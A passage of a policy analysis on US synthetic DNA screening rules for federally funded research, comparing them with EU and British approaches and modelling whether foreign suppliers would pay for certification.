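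A public list of certified suppliers tells honest buyers which companies they may use, but it also shows malicious buyers which companies are missing. Monrad and colleagues want screening policies to leave enough uncertainty that a malicious buyer cannot easily identify a supplier that might let an order through. The list makes this harder, although a missing company may still screen well. HHS could not realistically keep the list secret, because thousands of laboratories need it. This is another reason to cover every supplier, since a complete list would reveal nothing useful to a malicious buyer.

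A future president can revise or withdraw the policy, and the previous framework lasted only nine days past its first deadline. A company deciding whether to invest in certification therefore has to guess whether the rules will last long enough for it to recover its investment.

Gronvall's broader objection is that there are many ways to alter an organism without ordering synthetic DNA. She thinks screening is necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals for pandemics. Both would help in a natural or deliberate pandemic, but they are not a reason to do less screening, which costs the government very little by comparison.

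### AI developers and computational research

The policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, not on the companies that build AI models. So did the 2024 framework, even though it came from an executive order on AI. Officials in both administrations evidently found it easier to control the synthesis of a molecule than its design.

The White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research similarly leaves purely computational research alone unless an entity of concern is involved. It restricts dangerous gain-of-function research and "international research of concern", according to Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. An American team could therefore use an AI model to predict which changes would make a virus more transmissible, and the restrictions would normally begin only when the team planned to make or test the virus.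 The exemption spares much harmless modelling from review, but a dangerous prediction can spread as soon as someone publishes it, even if its author never does laboratory work. The policy does call for monitoring the dangers of AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

The July and November policies also define danger differently. Cobb explains that the July policy replaces oversight based on a limited list of pathogens with a judgement about the possible consequences of the research. The November policy still relies on an official list and an algorithm. The difference is partly justified, because a funding agency can spend weeks on a proposal, while a supplier has to process thousands of orders automatically. But a dangerous new design could fall within the July policy and still pass DNA screening if NIST's algorithm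 did not recognise it.

### Rules in other countries

The proposed EU Biotech Act would go further than the American policy by covering sales to private customers as well as publicly funded ones. The British government has so far relied on guidance. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* in 2024.

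| | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and the suppliers that sell to them | Every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the EU | Providers and users |
| Legal force | Condition of funding | Binding law, if adopted | Voluntary guidance |
| Main penalty | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility | Up to 5 percent of global revenue | None |
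| Status | Takes full effect in October 2027 | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | In use |

The EU's approach deals more directly with companies that save money by not screening. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* warns that, over time, even companies that see the value of screening may lose their incentive to invest in it. A law that binds every seller prevents companies that neglect screening from undercutting those that do it, at least within the EU. The disadvantage is that the EU law will probably take effect later than the American policy, because the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text and companies will then need time to prepare.

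Britain has official advice that companies are free to ignore, roughly as the United States did before 2024. Many British laboratories probably buy from large international suppliers that will want to qualify for the American list. Britain could get some of the benefit of American rules without passing its own, but its government would have no say in them.

New Zealand has also made order screening a central part of its biosecurity policy, according to Zakaria and colleagues. Its small market gives it little power over foreign suppliers, so it would gain more by recognising American or European certification than by asking suppliers to pass a separate test.

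### Will foreign suppliers screen to keep American customers?

Mehta and Hopkins argue that access to the American market could spread screening around the world, even where no law requires it. If American buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of worldwide purchases, and about three quarters of those purchases are for federally funded research, the policy covers roughly 23 to 30 percent of the world market. The share could be lower, because drug companies may account for a larger share of DNA purchases than of research.

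That is a lot of business for the industry to lose, but it is unevenly distributed. Consider a foreign supplier with annual sales of $10 million. Suppose that it makes $10 on each $100 order before screening, that screening costs $4 per order, and that certification costs another $100,000 a year. These figures are invented:

| Share of sales to federally funded American laboratories | Profit on those sales before screening | Cost of certification and screening only those orders | Cost of certification and screening all orders |
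|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | $250,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| 5 percent | $50,000 | $120,000 | $500,000 |

The supplier with many American customers would make $50,000 more by getting certified than by giving up those customers, but only if it could leave its other orders unscreened. The supplier with few American customers would make more by giving them up. With these figures, certification pays only if federally funded laboratories account for more than about 17 percent of sales.

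The main risk is therefore that a foreign company will screen only its American orders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative confirms that nothing requires suppliers to screen their private customers, and presumably nothing would require them to screen foreign customers either. Screening only American orders would give the United States little protection, because a dangerous pathogen made from DNA sold in another country could still reach it.

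Cheaper screening would change the result considerably. If screening cost $1 per order and certification cost $20,000, the supplier with many American customers could get certified and screen every order for $120,000, and still make a profit of $130,000 on its American business. Even the supplier with few American customers could afford to screen those customers' orders. Free software and efficient certification might therefore do as much to spread screening as the threat of losing customers.

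There is little direct evidence yet. Only one Chinese company had declared its adherence to the American framework by January 2026, which is not encouraging, but the framework's status was so unclear by then that companies had little reason to do so. The number of foreign companies on HHS's list in late 2027 will be a much better test.

American buyers will have the least influence over suppliers that mainly serve their own countries. Zakaria and colleagues find that many providers in low- and middle-income countries have no duty to screen, often because their governments have not yet considered the issue rather than because anyone opposes it. These providers have few American customers to lose, so free tools, training and help with drafting rules would probably achieve more there. In Europe, the Biotech Act could cover the suppliers that the American policy misses, particularly if the EU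 and NIST accept each other's tests, so that a company selling in both markets pays for certification only once.
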